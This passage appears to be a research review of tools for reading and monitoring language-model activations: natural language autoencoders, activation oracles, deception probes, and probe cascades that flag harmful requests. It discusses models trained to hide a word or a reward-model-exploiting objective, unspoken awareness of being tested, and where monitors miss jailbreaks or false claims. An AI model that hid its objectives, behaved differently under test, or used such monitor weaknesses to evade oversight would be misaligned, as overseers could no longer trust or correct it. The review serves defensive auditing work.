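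Varying the subject model's training while keeping the text the same avoids this problem. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used this control on a related kind of decoder, trained by reconstructing activations. Three copies of a model, each trained to hide a different word, processed the same message, and the decoder named each copy's word at 12% to 25% of the positions in the message. A decoder that only recovered the text from the activations would have given the same answer for all three.

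Evaluators also need to count how often the decoder names a hidden word for a model that isn't hiding it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this for another set of models with hidden words. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of copies that were hiding something else, so the decoder's high success rate on the copy that was hiding "book" was much weaker evidence than it seemed that the decoder had detected the word.

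## Decoders whose descriptions must rebuild the activation

An activation oracle receives a question, which it can use to guess the answer, and often the activations of many tokens, from which it can recover the text. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published an equally strong decoder that sees only one activation and no question, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The decoder has to keep its description short, and its training score depends on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone. They call the pair of models a natural language autoencoder.

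### How the two models work together

Both models start as copies of the subject model. The describer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. A training step goes as follows:

1. The subject model processes a text. The researchers save its activation at one token, from a middle or late layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. The describer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in the place of one token. It writes a description of under 500 tokens.
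3. The reconstructor reads the description and outputs an estimate of the activation. It sees neither the original text nor the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both models to make the estimate more accurate.

If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the estimate, the loss is

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor can learn from this error by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement instead, because its output is a series of word choices, which regression can't train. In the version for open models, the describer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to the smallest errors more likely.

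To measure progress, the researchers compare L with the error of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Suppose that guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15. The pair then explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance. A perfect pair would score 1, and a pair that did no better than guessing the average would score 0.

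A plain copy of the subject model wrote nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it had never received one as input. The researchers therefore gave both models preliminary training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The describer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the pair explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Joint training raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the pairs they evaluated.

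### What restrains the describer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the describer could infer more than the activation contains and describe structure that isn't there. They contrast it with probes and sparse autoencoders, whose simple linear operations presumably make this less likely. The describer is a full language model, so by the usual argument for weak tools it has far too much capacity.

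They still have two reasons to expect that the describer will not invent much. First, they speculate that it has less material from which to draw its own conclusions, because a single activation contains much less than the whole text. Second, they argue that a description written without a question is better evidence than an answer to one. If an overseer asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without reading the activation. The describer has no such cue, so if it mentions Russian unprompted, the idea more probably came from the activation.

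In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers studied an early version that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which nobody would have thought to ask an oracle about. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

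The limit on length kept the describer from passing on a full copy of the training texts, which were longer than 500 tokens, although it sometimes quoted sentences. It could still pass on a summary, which takes much less room, and its preliminary training had taught it to write summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the summaries used in that training from the text, without seeing any activations, so the describer began by imitating another model's guesses about a model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

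Another possible shortcut is a private code, since the loss doesn't require words to have their usual meanings. In some early runs without the preliminary training, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The finished pairs showed little sign of such a code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor must have relied mainly on the ordinary meaning.

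### Themes and details

The descriptions still contain many false statements. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the description of a short poem wrongly attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the text.

To study such errors, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 describer on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model extract each checkable claim from the descriptions and compare it with the text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about details. For instance, one description of a passage on Korean historical records gave the correct subject but named a source that was not in the passage. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

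The reconstructions improved greatly during training, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Training on reconstruction therefore didn't seem to cause the false claims, but it didn't remove them either.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction got. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. We would expect this if the reconstructor served as a check on the describer's accuracy. But the differences were noisy within individual texts, so an overseer can't use them to tell which claims in a description are true. Repetition was a more practical guide, since claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

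All these results concern claims about the text, because those are the claims people can check. An overseer is more interested in claims about what the model believes or intends, and nobody has measured how often those are false.

### Why a good score tolerates false claims

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a false description can pass this test if it is distinctive.

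*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a published pair for Qwen2.5-7B, using 40 real conversations. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned several descriptions into activations, and the description whose activation was closest to the real one won. The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations.

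The other competitors were copies of the right description that another model had edited to make one claim false. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won 60.2% of these comparisons, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, which is compatible with guessing. The altered descriptions also identified their own activation among all 40 about 95% of the time, as reliably as the originals did.

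Geometry explains why a false claim barely affects the score. The reconstructor's estimate was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moved the estimate by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error is therefore about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees, an increase of 0.06 degrees. The table shows the average increase for different changes.

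| Change to the description | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One word replaced without regard to meaning | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, with every claim still true | 1.78° |
| Description of a different conversation | 23.86° |

Paraphrasing a description while keeping it true reduced reconstruction accuracy more than making it false with only small changes to the wording. Training therefore gives the describer little reward for getting a single detail right.

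Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. Some of their claims were probably invented too, and nothing would make the reconstructor favor one invention over another, so it may be somewhat better than 60% at telling true claims from false ones. The competitors also tested only facts about the conversation, which somebody could check by reading it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims in the same way, taken from a published pair for the same model. Dingeto changed each claim to a false alternative and counted the claim as grounded if the reconstruction became clearly worse. Only about 2% were grounded. This is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstructions were still good overall. They stayed good when a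 paraphrase changed the wording but failed when the content words were missing. The general subject of the text seems to account for most of the reconstruction score.

Dingeto also found that most of the specific facts were hard to read from the activation by any means. Linear probes recovered them about a third as accurately as the general subject. If an activation does not contain a name or a number, training on reconstruction can't reward the describer for giving the right one, and a describer that has learned to write detailed summaries will presumably make up a plausible one.

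Dingeto found another fault using small artificial models for which the exact truth was known. In all five runs with standard training, the describer and the reconstructor developed a private code, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor made almost no use of the false wording but still used the true claims. Such a reconstructor can therefore help detect a private code, though it can't catch false claims that affect neither reconstructor.

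As a remedy, Dingeto trained the subject model to keep chosen information in a form a linear probe can read, then used the probe to check the describer's claims. On a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. This method uses a weak tool to check a strong one, but it covers only information that developers choose in advance, and adding it to a finished model requires further training.

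### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test how a model behaves in dangerous situations by simulating them. If the model recognises the simulation, it may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not mention what it has noticed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to look for such unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6.

For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens of the model's response. They counted a transcript as aware if any description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. This happened in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while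 coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary use of its chat service.

These differences alone don't show that the subject model had noticed it was being tested. The describer began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can probably recognise SWE-bench problems. If it recovers the gist of one from an activation, it may identify the benchmark and describe a test that the subject model had not recognised.

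The researchers therefore tried to change the model's belief to see whether the descriptions changed too. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it the same on all eleven evaluations they tested, although several of the differences were within the noise. The describer could still be guessing, because a realistic prompt also gives it less reason to describe a test.

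In a better test, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed the activations. They took the model's activations on a prompt that told it it was being tested, subtracted its activations on a neutral prompt, and then either added the difference to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. Adding the difference raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measured awareness. Since the prompts didn't change, the describer must have responded to something other than how much they looked like tests. This is good evidence that the describer reads this concept from the activations, though some of its reports may still be guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the percentages as useful only for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly the model believes anything.

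The method also missed test awareness that the model stated openly. On a test in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated it. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response with thousands, and each description takes hundreds of tokens to write, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical. But even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A description of a single token can leave out what the model has just written, even though the describer has plenty of capacity.

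### An audit for a hidden objective

The descriptions also helped in a test where overseers had to find out what was wrong with a model. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

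An AI agent had to discover that this model's odd habits came from exploiting known flaws in reward models. With descriptions but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to suggest chocolate, and the descriptions of its activations labelled this as an example of known reward-model biases.

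Sparse dictionaries did not reliably help with any combination of tools. They had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits. This is to be expected of a dictionary trained on general text, where the idea is rare or absent. A describer doesn't need a dictionary entry for an idea because it can put any idea into words.

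However, the comparison was not quite even. The dictionary and the describer were both trained on general text, but the describer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. It may have recalled the study from its own memory instead of reading it from the activation. The audit would still have reached a true conclusion, since that memory came from the subject model. But the source would matter to an overseer who wanted to know whether the model was thinking about reward models at that moment.

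The hidden-word test in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* rules out this kind of memory, because its describers had trained only on the original models, not on the copies that were hiding words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, further training the describer on the differences between a copy's activations and the original's made it better at recovering words from copies it had not trained on.

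In the audit, describers trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned specific habits. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it usually found the Oxford study quickly and gained nothing from the descriptions.

### Mathematics without written steps

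*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, published in June 2026, tested whether a describer can report how a model solves a problem internally, using about 900 competition problems for school students. The subject models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had publicly available trained pairs. Each model had to answer immediately, without writing any steps, and the describer read its activation just before the answer.

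The researchers first asked whether accurate reconstructions could prove that the descriptions contained the details of a calculation. Suppose many versions of one problem differ only in a number, such as the price of a can of soup. A description that ignored the price would lead to the same reconstruction for every version, and the best such reconstruction is roughly the average of the activations. If the actual reconstructions were more accurate than that average, the descriptions would have to carry information that depends on the price. If they stayed more accurate after another model paraphrased the descriptions, a private code couldn't be responsible.

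The argument failed at its first step, because the average was more accurate than the reconstructions for all three models. For Qwen, this was true even across entirely different problems. A pair can score high on general text and still fail here. In the made-up example above, the total variance was 0.5 and the error was 0.15, so the pair scored 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. If the variance among versions of one soup problem is only 0.05, the same error gives a score of 1 − 0.15/0.05 = −2, which is much worse than guessing the average.

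Descriptions can fail this test even if they reflect the price. Gemma's reconstructions changed with the price in the right direction, Llama's did so weakly, and Qwen's showed no sign of it. Much of Qwen's error across different problems was a constant offset. After correction for that offset, more than three quarters of its reconstructions beat the average.

As a text-only baseline, the researchers next showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten real descriptions and asked it to make up new ones from the problems alone. A single made-up description usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten did about as well. Choosing the best of ten requires the real activation, so the choice gave the baseline at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the activation for each problem. A real description therefore seems to contain slightly more information than a typical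 guess from the text, which is far too little to establish that it reports the model's reasoning.

Gemma answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly and 78 incorrectly. The descriptions mentioned its answer in 84% of the correct cases and 47% of the incorrect ones, and singled it out in 42% of the correct cases and none of the incorrect ones. Reasoning that led coherently to the answer appeared in 16% of the descriptions before right answers and in only one description before a wrong answer. A describer that had recovered the problem and guessed the answer would produce this pattern, because it is easier to make up sound reasoning for a right answer than for a wrong one.

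The subject model may also not yet have computed its answer at the layer that the describer read. A linear probe predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the describer's layer it did no better than always guessing "1". The probe had little training data, so this is only tentative evidence.

### Testing a description by editing it

An overseer can check whether a description matters to the model's behaviour by changing it. The reconstructor turns the original and the edited description into two activations, and the overseer adds the difference, d, to the real activation h:

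h′ = h + α‖h‖ × d/‖d‖,

where α sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet that Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit and its rhymes in the description to a mouse and suitable rhymes, and the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half of the time.

In another case, even numbers earned a reward under the system prompt, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and was more effective than adding a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it could not have worked just by making particular words more likely.

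The June study had a similar success with Gemma, which had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a type of composite number, the smallest of which is 561. When the researchers replaced this with a correct account of the problem and added the difference to Gemma's activation, Gemma answered 6.

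This is weaker evidence than it seems that the description had found the cause of the mistake, because Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same cause from the problem and the wrong answer alone. The researchers then tried edits on 65 promising problems. The edit made for each problem corrected Gemma's answer on 11 of them, and an edit from a random other problem corrected it on 10. Apparently, almost any disturbance could correct Gemma's answer in some of these cases.

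A change in behaviour after an edit is therefore weak evidence unless unrelated edits fail to produce the same change. The reward experiment used a random vector for comparison, but a random vector may disturb a model less than a difference between two realistic descriptions does, so edits from unrelated descriptions are a stricter control.

### Passing on a few concepts

A narrow channel can also come before the decoder. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a linear encoder that scores each activation against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 that score highest. A decoder built on the subject model receives only these concepts and a question, not the activation, and writes an answer. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it can't choose concepts to support a particular answer. *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*,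 an essay by one of the paper's authors, presents the channel as a way to keep the answers grounded in the subject model's representations.

This system uses prediction instead of reconstruction. Huang and colleagues split web text passages into three parts of 16 tokens each. The subject model, Llama-3.1-8B, read the first two parts, the encoder passed on concepts from the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user.

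The channel reduced accuracy slightly on some tasks and a lot on others. On questions about the user's age and gender, which were not part of the question training, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations, when the first stage of training was long enough. The researchers also asked what Llama was thinking about when a disguised prompt was about to make it give dangerous instructions. When the prompt presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the danger 50% of the time, while LatentQA and direct questions to Llama each did so less than 30% of the time. On another type of disguise, removing the channel after training more than tripled the decoder's success rate, which shows that the channel had blocked information present in the activations.

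The channel is narrow compared with a full activation, but it is wide enough for text inversion. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, so the choice alone can carry up to 196 bits per token, while 17 bits are enough to name any token in Llama's vocabulary. Text inversion could therefore explain the results of a test in which Llama had to find a large prime number and the prompt contained a secret hint with the answer. The decoders' descriptions often indicated that Llama was using the hint, which Llama's own answers rarely disclosed. But the decoders read activations from the prompt that contained the hint, so their descriptions could have been based on the hint's presence there rather than on evidence that Llama used it.

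Unlike with a free description, people can look up which concepts the decoder received. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half of the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts and responsibility. Huang and colleagues take this as supporting evidence, but it is weak because the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on almost any prompt. A comparison with harmless requests would have helped settle this.

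A second example has better support. Llama often wrongly answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which would be correct if these were dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of such questions, and earlier work by Kevin Meng and colleagues found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. The decoder mentioned times and dates in only about 30% of cases, so it usually left out something that its short list of concepts contained.

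## Probes that watch models in use

Natural language autoencoders are too slow to run on all the traffic of a popular model, but a probe can score every token of every conversation with very little extra compute. AI companies therefore use probes to look for dangerous requests while their models are in use. These probes have to catch them without disturbing ordinary users, so researchers can measure what a weak tool misses.

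Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published such measurements in January 2026. Kramár and colleagues' findings on detecting cyberattack requests shaped the probes that Google runs on Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for stopping people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

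### From token scores to a verdict

Let x₁ to xₙ be one layer's activations for a conversation of n tokens. A linear probe with weights w gives each token a score, s_t = w · x_t. A monitor has to turn these scores into one number for the whole conversation and compare it with a threshold. The simplest choices are

mean = (1/n) Σ s_t and maximum = max s_t.

A compromise is to average every run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and keep the highest average. An attention probe learns a second list of weights, q, which determines how much each token counts:

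attention score = Σ a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ exp(q · x_u).

Here v does the job of w, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens.

Suppose harmless tokens score −1 and each token in a ten-token harmful passage scores 5. In the attention probe, let q · x_t be 6 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so that each harmful token counts about 400 times as much as a harmless one. A probe raises an alarm when its output is above 0.

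| Way of combining scores | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | Same passage in 1,000,000 tokens | 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which wrongly scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Highest average of ten neighbours | 5 | 5 | −0.4 |
| Attention | 3.8 | −0.98 | 0.7 |

Averaging the probe's scores across all tokens misses the harmful passage even in the 1,000-token text, and taking the maximum score triggers a false alarm when a single stray token scores high. Weighting the scores by attention detects the passage in the 1,000-token text, but in a million-token text the harmless tokens together outweigh it.

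The first three methods use one weight for each number in the activation. They make different mistakes but can memorise about the same amount. Attention doubles the number of weights and lets one property of a token determine how much another property counts. Passing each activation through a small neural network before scoring it adds much more capacity, because the network can combine features, as in the two-bit example. The attention probes for Gemini do this with a network of two layers, each 100 units wide, followed by ten separate sets of attention weights.

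### Detecting cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested the probes on several kinds of data not used in training, including jailbreaks and harmful requests hidden in very long prompts full of code. For comparison, they asked Gemini models to classify the same requests.

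They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on separate data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The table gives results on the test data as percentages.

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed jailbreaks | Weighted error |
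|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 10.6 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 2.04 |

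On short attacks, the linear probe that averages its scores caught 86% and the best attention probe in the table caught 91%. The large difference on long attacks comes mostly from how the probes combine scores. The ordinary attention probe had far more capacity than the linear one but still missed 88% of long attacks. Restricting attention to windows of ten tokens reduced the miss rate to 3% without adding any weights. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts reduced it to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

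More capacity did help reduce false alarms. A linear probe scored by its highest moving average caught nearly all the long attacks and jailbreaks, but it also raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security, compared with 11% for the attention probe with windows. Telling an attack from a discussion of attacks seems to require more than adding up suspicious features.

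The table may overstate how much worse linear probes perform than larger ones. On public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, reached 0.944 and the best larger probes reached 0.975. The researchers blame the linear probe's low score on their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many weights. Most of the larger probes' apparent advantage on those datasets therefore came from poor training of the linear probe.

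In the paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro score slightly higher than every probe, although the paper also states that one of its probes outperforms all the language models. The error bars are wide, so the best probes and these two larger models are more fairly described as comparable. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

### A linear probe that reads every layer

Anthropic's researchers kept the probe linear but joined the activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long input vector for each token. For a model with a few dozen layers of several thousand numbers each, such a probe has well over 100,000 weights. It still can't multiply two features together, but it can memorise much more than a probe on one layer.

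The training labels described whole exchanges, while the probe had to judge a reply as the model wrote it. Suppose that two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the error at each position by

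weight_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u),

where z_t is the averaged score. If the opening scores −3 and a later harmful passage scores 3, an error in the passage counts about 400 times as much as an error in the opening. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same formula heavily penalises any confident alarm, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to cut off a reply.

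The researchers compared this probe with two separate language models trained for the same task. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and ran it on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by human testers. With the probe, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. It did better than the smaller language model and almost as well as the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse when it read fewer layers. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, a difference that would matter to chemists and biologists but didn't show up in the refusal rate on ordinary conversations.

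Probes need negligible computation compared with language models. An all-layer probe takes a few hundred thousand operations per token, while even a language model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

### Detection at one false alarm in a hundred

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) reported a comparison less favourable to probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted to flag conversations in which a model's response could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B using examples written by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, mostly written by people.

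The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are high-stakes. The probe would find 430 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. The language model would do little better, at about 5%, so neither is accurate enough to block conversations by itself.

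More capacity made little difference here. The attention probe was the best design during development, but the mean probe was nearly as good, and did better when there were few training examples. Training data from the setting where the probe would be used helped more. Adding just 32 labelled conversations of this kind improved the probe markedly, and with more of them it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same task. The researchers did not give the language models the same extra training, so this doesn't show that probes would still do better if both had it.

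The probes' performance on new material was also uneven. On a collection of harmful prompts in several languages, they beat every language model tested except Llama-3.3-70B. On a collection about mental health, they did worse than nearly all the language models, and the researchers do not know why. Handwritten examples revealed some simple shortcuts. The attention probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed.

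### Adding products of features

A polynomial probe adds capacity in a more controlled way. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, started from a linear probe on the average activation, z, and added terms for products of two coordinates, then three, and so on up to five:

score = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

The second sum can compute the comparison that the linear probe could not compute in the two-bit example. There are far too many possible products to give each its own weight, so the researchers built each group of terms from 64 learned directions. They trained the groups one at a time and kept the earlier ones fixed, so stopping after the linear part gives the original linear probe.

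The probes were trained to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts written to deceive safety systems. On activations from four language models, the full polynomial raised the F1 score on the test set by 0.04 to 1.35 points. For Gemma 3 27B, it used about 257 times as many weights as the linear probe. Gains were larger on some subjects, with accuracy rising by almost 10 percentage points for prompts about people's private information and about social stereotypes.

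For Qwen3-30B, the polynomial probe scored 97.62 on prompts held back from the training set, and the linear probe scored 95.77. On the separate test set, they scored 85.57 and 85.53, so almost none of the gain carried over. A bilinear probe, which also scores products of features, beat the linear probe by 1.33 points on the held-back prompts but trailed it by 0.66 on the test set. The extra capacity mostly fitted patterns specific to the training data.

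A more complex probe can also generalise better. On ToxicChat, a dataset that none of the probes had trained on, Gemma's polynomial probe caught 82% of toxic prompts with 8% false alarms, while the linear probe caught 79% with 13%. Overseers can't know in advance whether a more complex probe will generalise better or worse, but they can find out by testing it on new data.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger classifier

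A cascade uses a cheap classifier on all traffic and a more expensive one only on the cases that the first can't settle. If the first stage costs c₁ per conversation, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p, the average cost is

c₁ + p × c₂.

Anthropic tried two designs. In the older one, a small language model checked every exchange at about a third of the price of the second-stage model, and passed on about 10%. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the average cost was

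1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units.

In the newer design, an all-layer linear probe replaces the small language model. It costs almost nothing and passed on 5.5% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, so the average cost was

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units.

This is about one eighth of the compute the older design used, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the saving comes from removing the small language model, which accounted for 77% of the older design's total.

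A cascade also changes how accurate the probe has to be. A false alarm in the first stage uses a little computation and does not block a user, so overseers can set a much lower threshold. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probe could send 20% to 40% of harmless conversations to the second stage, and at those rates it catches far more than 43% of the high-stakes ones. But an attack that the probe scores too low never reaches the second stage. If the probe sends on 98% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Even a perfect second stage could only raise this to 98%.

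In several tests, a cascade was more accurate than its stronger stage used alone. The Gemini cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone while passing only 8% of requests to Flash, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic's system and McKenzie and colleagues' system both combine the two stages' scores for the cases passed on. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, combining the scores improved on the probe alone even when the second stage was a one-billion-parameter model that, on its own, performed worse than the probe.

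Averaging classifiers helps when they make different mistakes. Anthropic's probe and its Haiku-based classifier agreed less on how to rank jailbreak attempts than two language-model classifiers did, and combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. The probe may have picked up something in Claude's activations that the text did not reveal, but the gain doesn't prove this. The probe is a weighted sum, so it would probably make different mistakes from a language model even if both had the same information.

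Anthropic's newer system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness, compared with five in 569,000 attempts against the older cascade. One weakness is too few to show that the newer system is safer, but the testers found no sign that using less compute had made it weaker.

Oldfield and colleagues built a cascade into their polynomial probe. It computes the linear part first and adds the products only if the estimated probability of harm is still close to one half. The cascade was nearly as accurate as the full polynomial and used, on average, only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

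### Flags that accuse the model

The labels in all these tests describe the conversation, so people can check them by reading it. But a deception probe is meant to detect whether the subject model is trying to mislead somebody. People can't check that by reading a single reply, because the model may say something false by mistake or use a true statement to deceive.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others used linear probes to detect strategic deception, and McKenzie and colleagues describe the results as reliable across diverse datasets. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether anyone can yet establish such reliability. An evaluation needs examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the three argue that the field lacks such examples. They consider several proposed workarounds and find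 them useful but insufficient by themselves.

One way to get examples of lying is to tell a model to lie. The replies are then false, but the model is following an instruction. A probe trained on them might detect the instruction, the role the model is playing or the tone of the text instead of the lying. Keeping the probe linear would do little to prevent this, because a linear probe can usually read such features from the activations. A more complex probe could exploit additional shortcuts, and would score better in any evaluation that contained them.

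Truth probes are based on the idea that a model "knows" when it is making something up, so its activations should differ. But Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned. When a false answer came from a strong but misleading association in the training data, the activations largely overlapped with those for true answers, and standard detection methods failed. False answers with no such basis were easy to detect. A probe tested mostly on these easy cases would seem to detect falsehood when it actually detected a lack of recall. Extra capacity can't do much to help a probe detect false answers based on misleading associations if the activations barely distinguish them from true ones.

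### Training a probe on another model's activations

If a probe reads information private to the subject model, it should do worse with activations from a different model that processes the same text. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison as a control. It is stricter than a text-only baseline that asks a model for its opinion, because the probe can use everything the other model computes about the text.

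In one study, researchers tested whether a probe could predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. They tested this for Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. To predict Qwen's success, for example, they trained one probe on Qwen's own activations at the end of the question and others on Llama's and Gemma's, using Qwen's results as the labels for all of them. They also tried a model designed to represent texts for search, which doesn't answer questions.

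On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. On factual questions, probes on another model did about as well for two of the three subject models, and in mathematics they did as well for all three. An overseer who saw only the first probe's accuracy might have concluded that Qwen has an internal signal of when it will fail, but much of that accuracy could have come from recognising hard questions.

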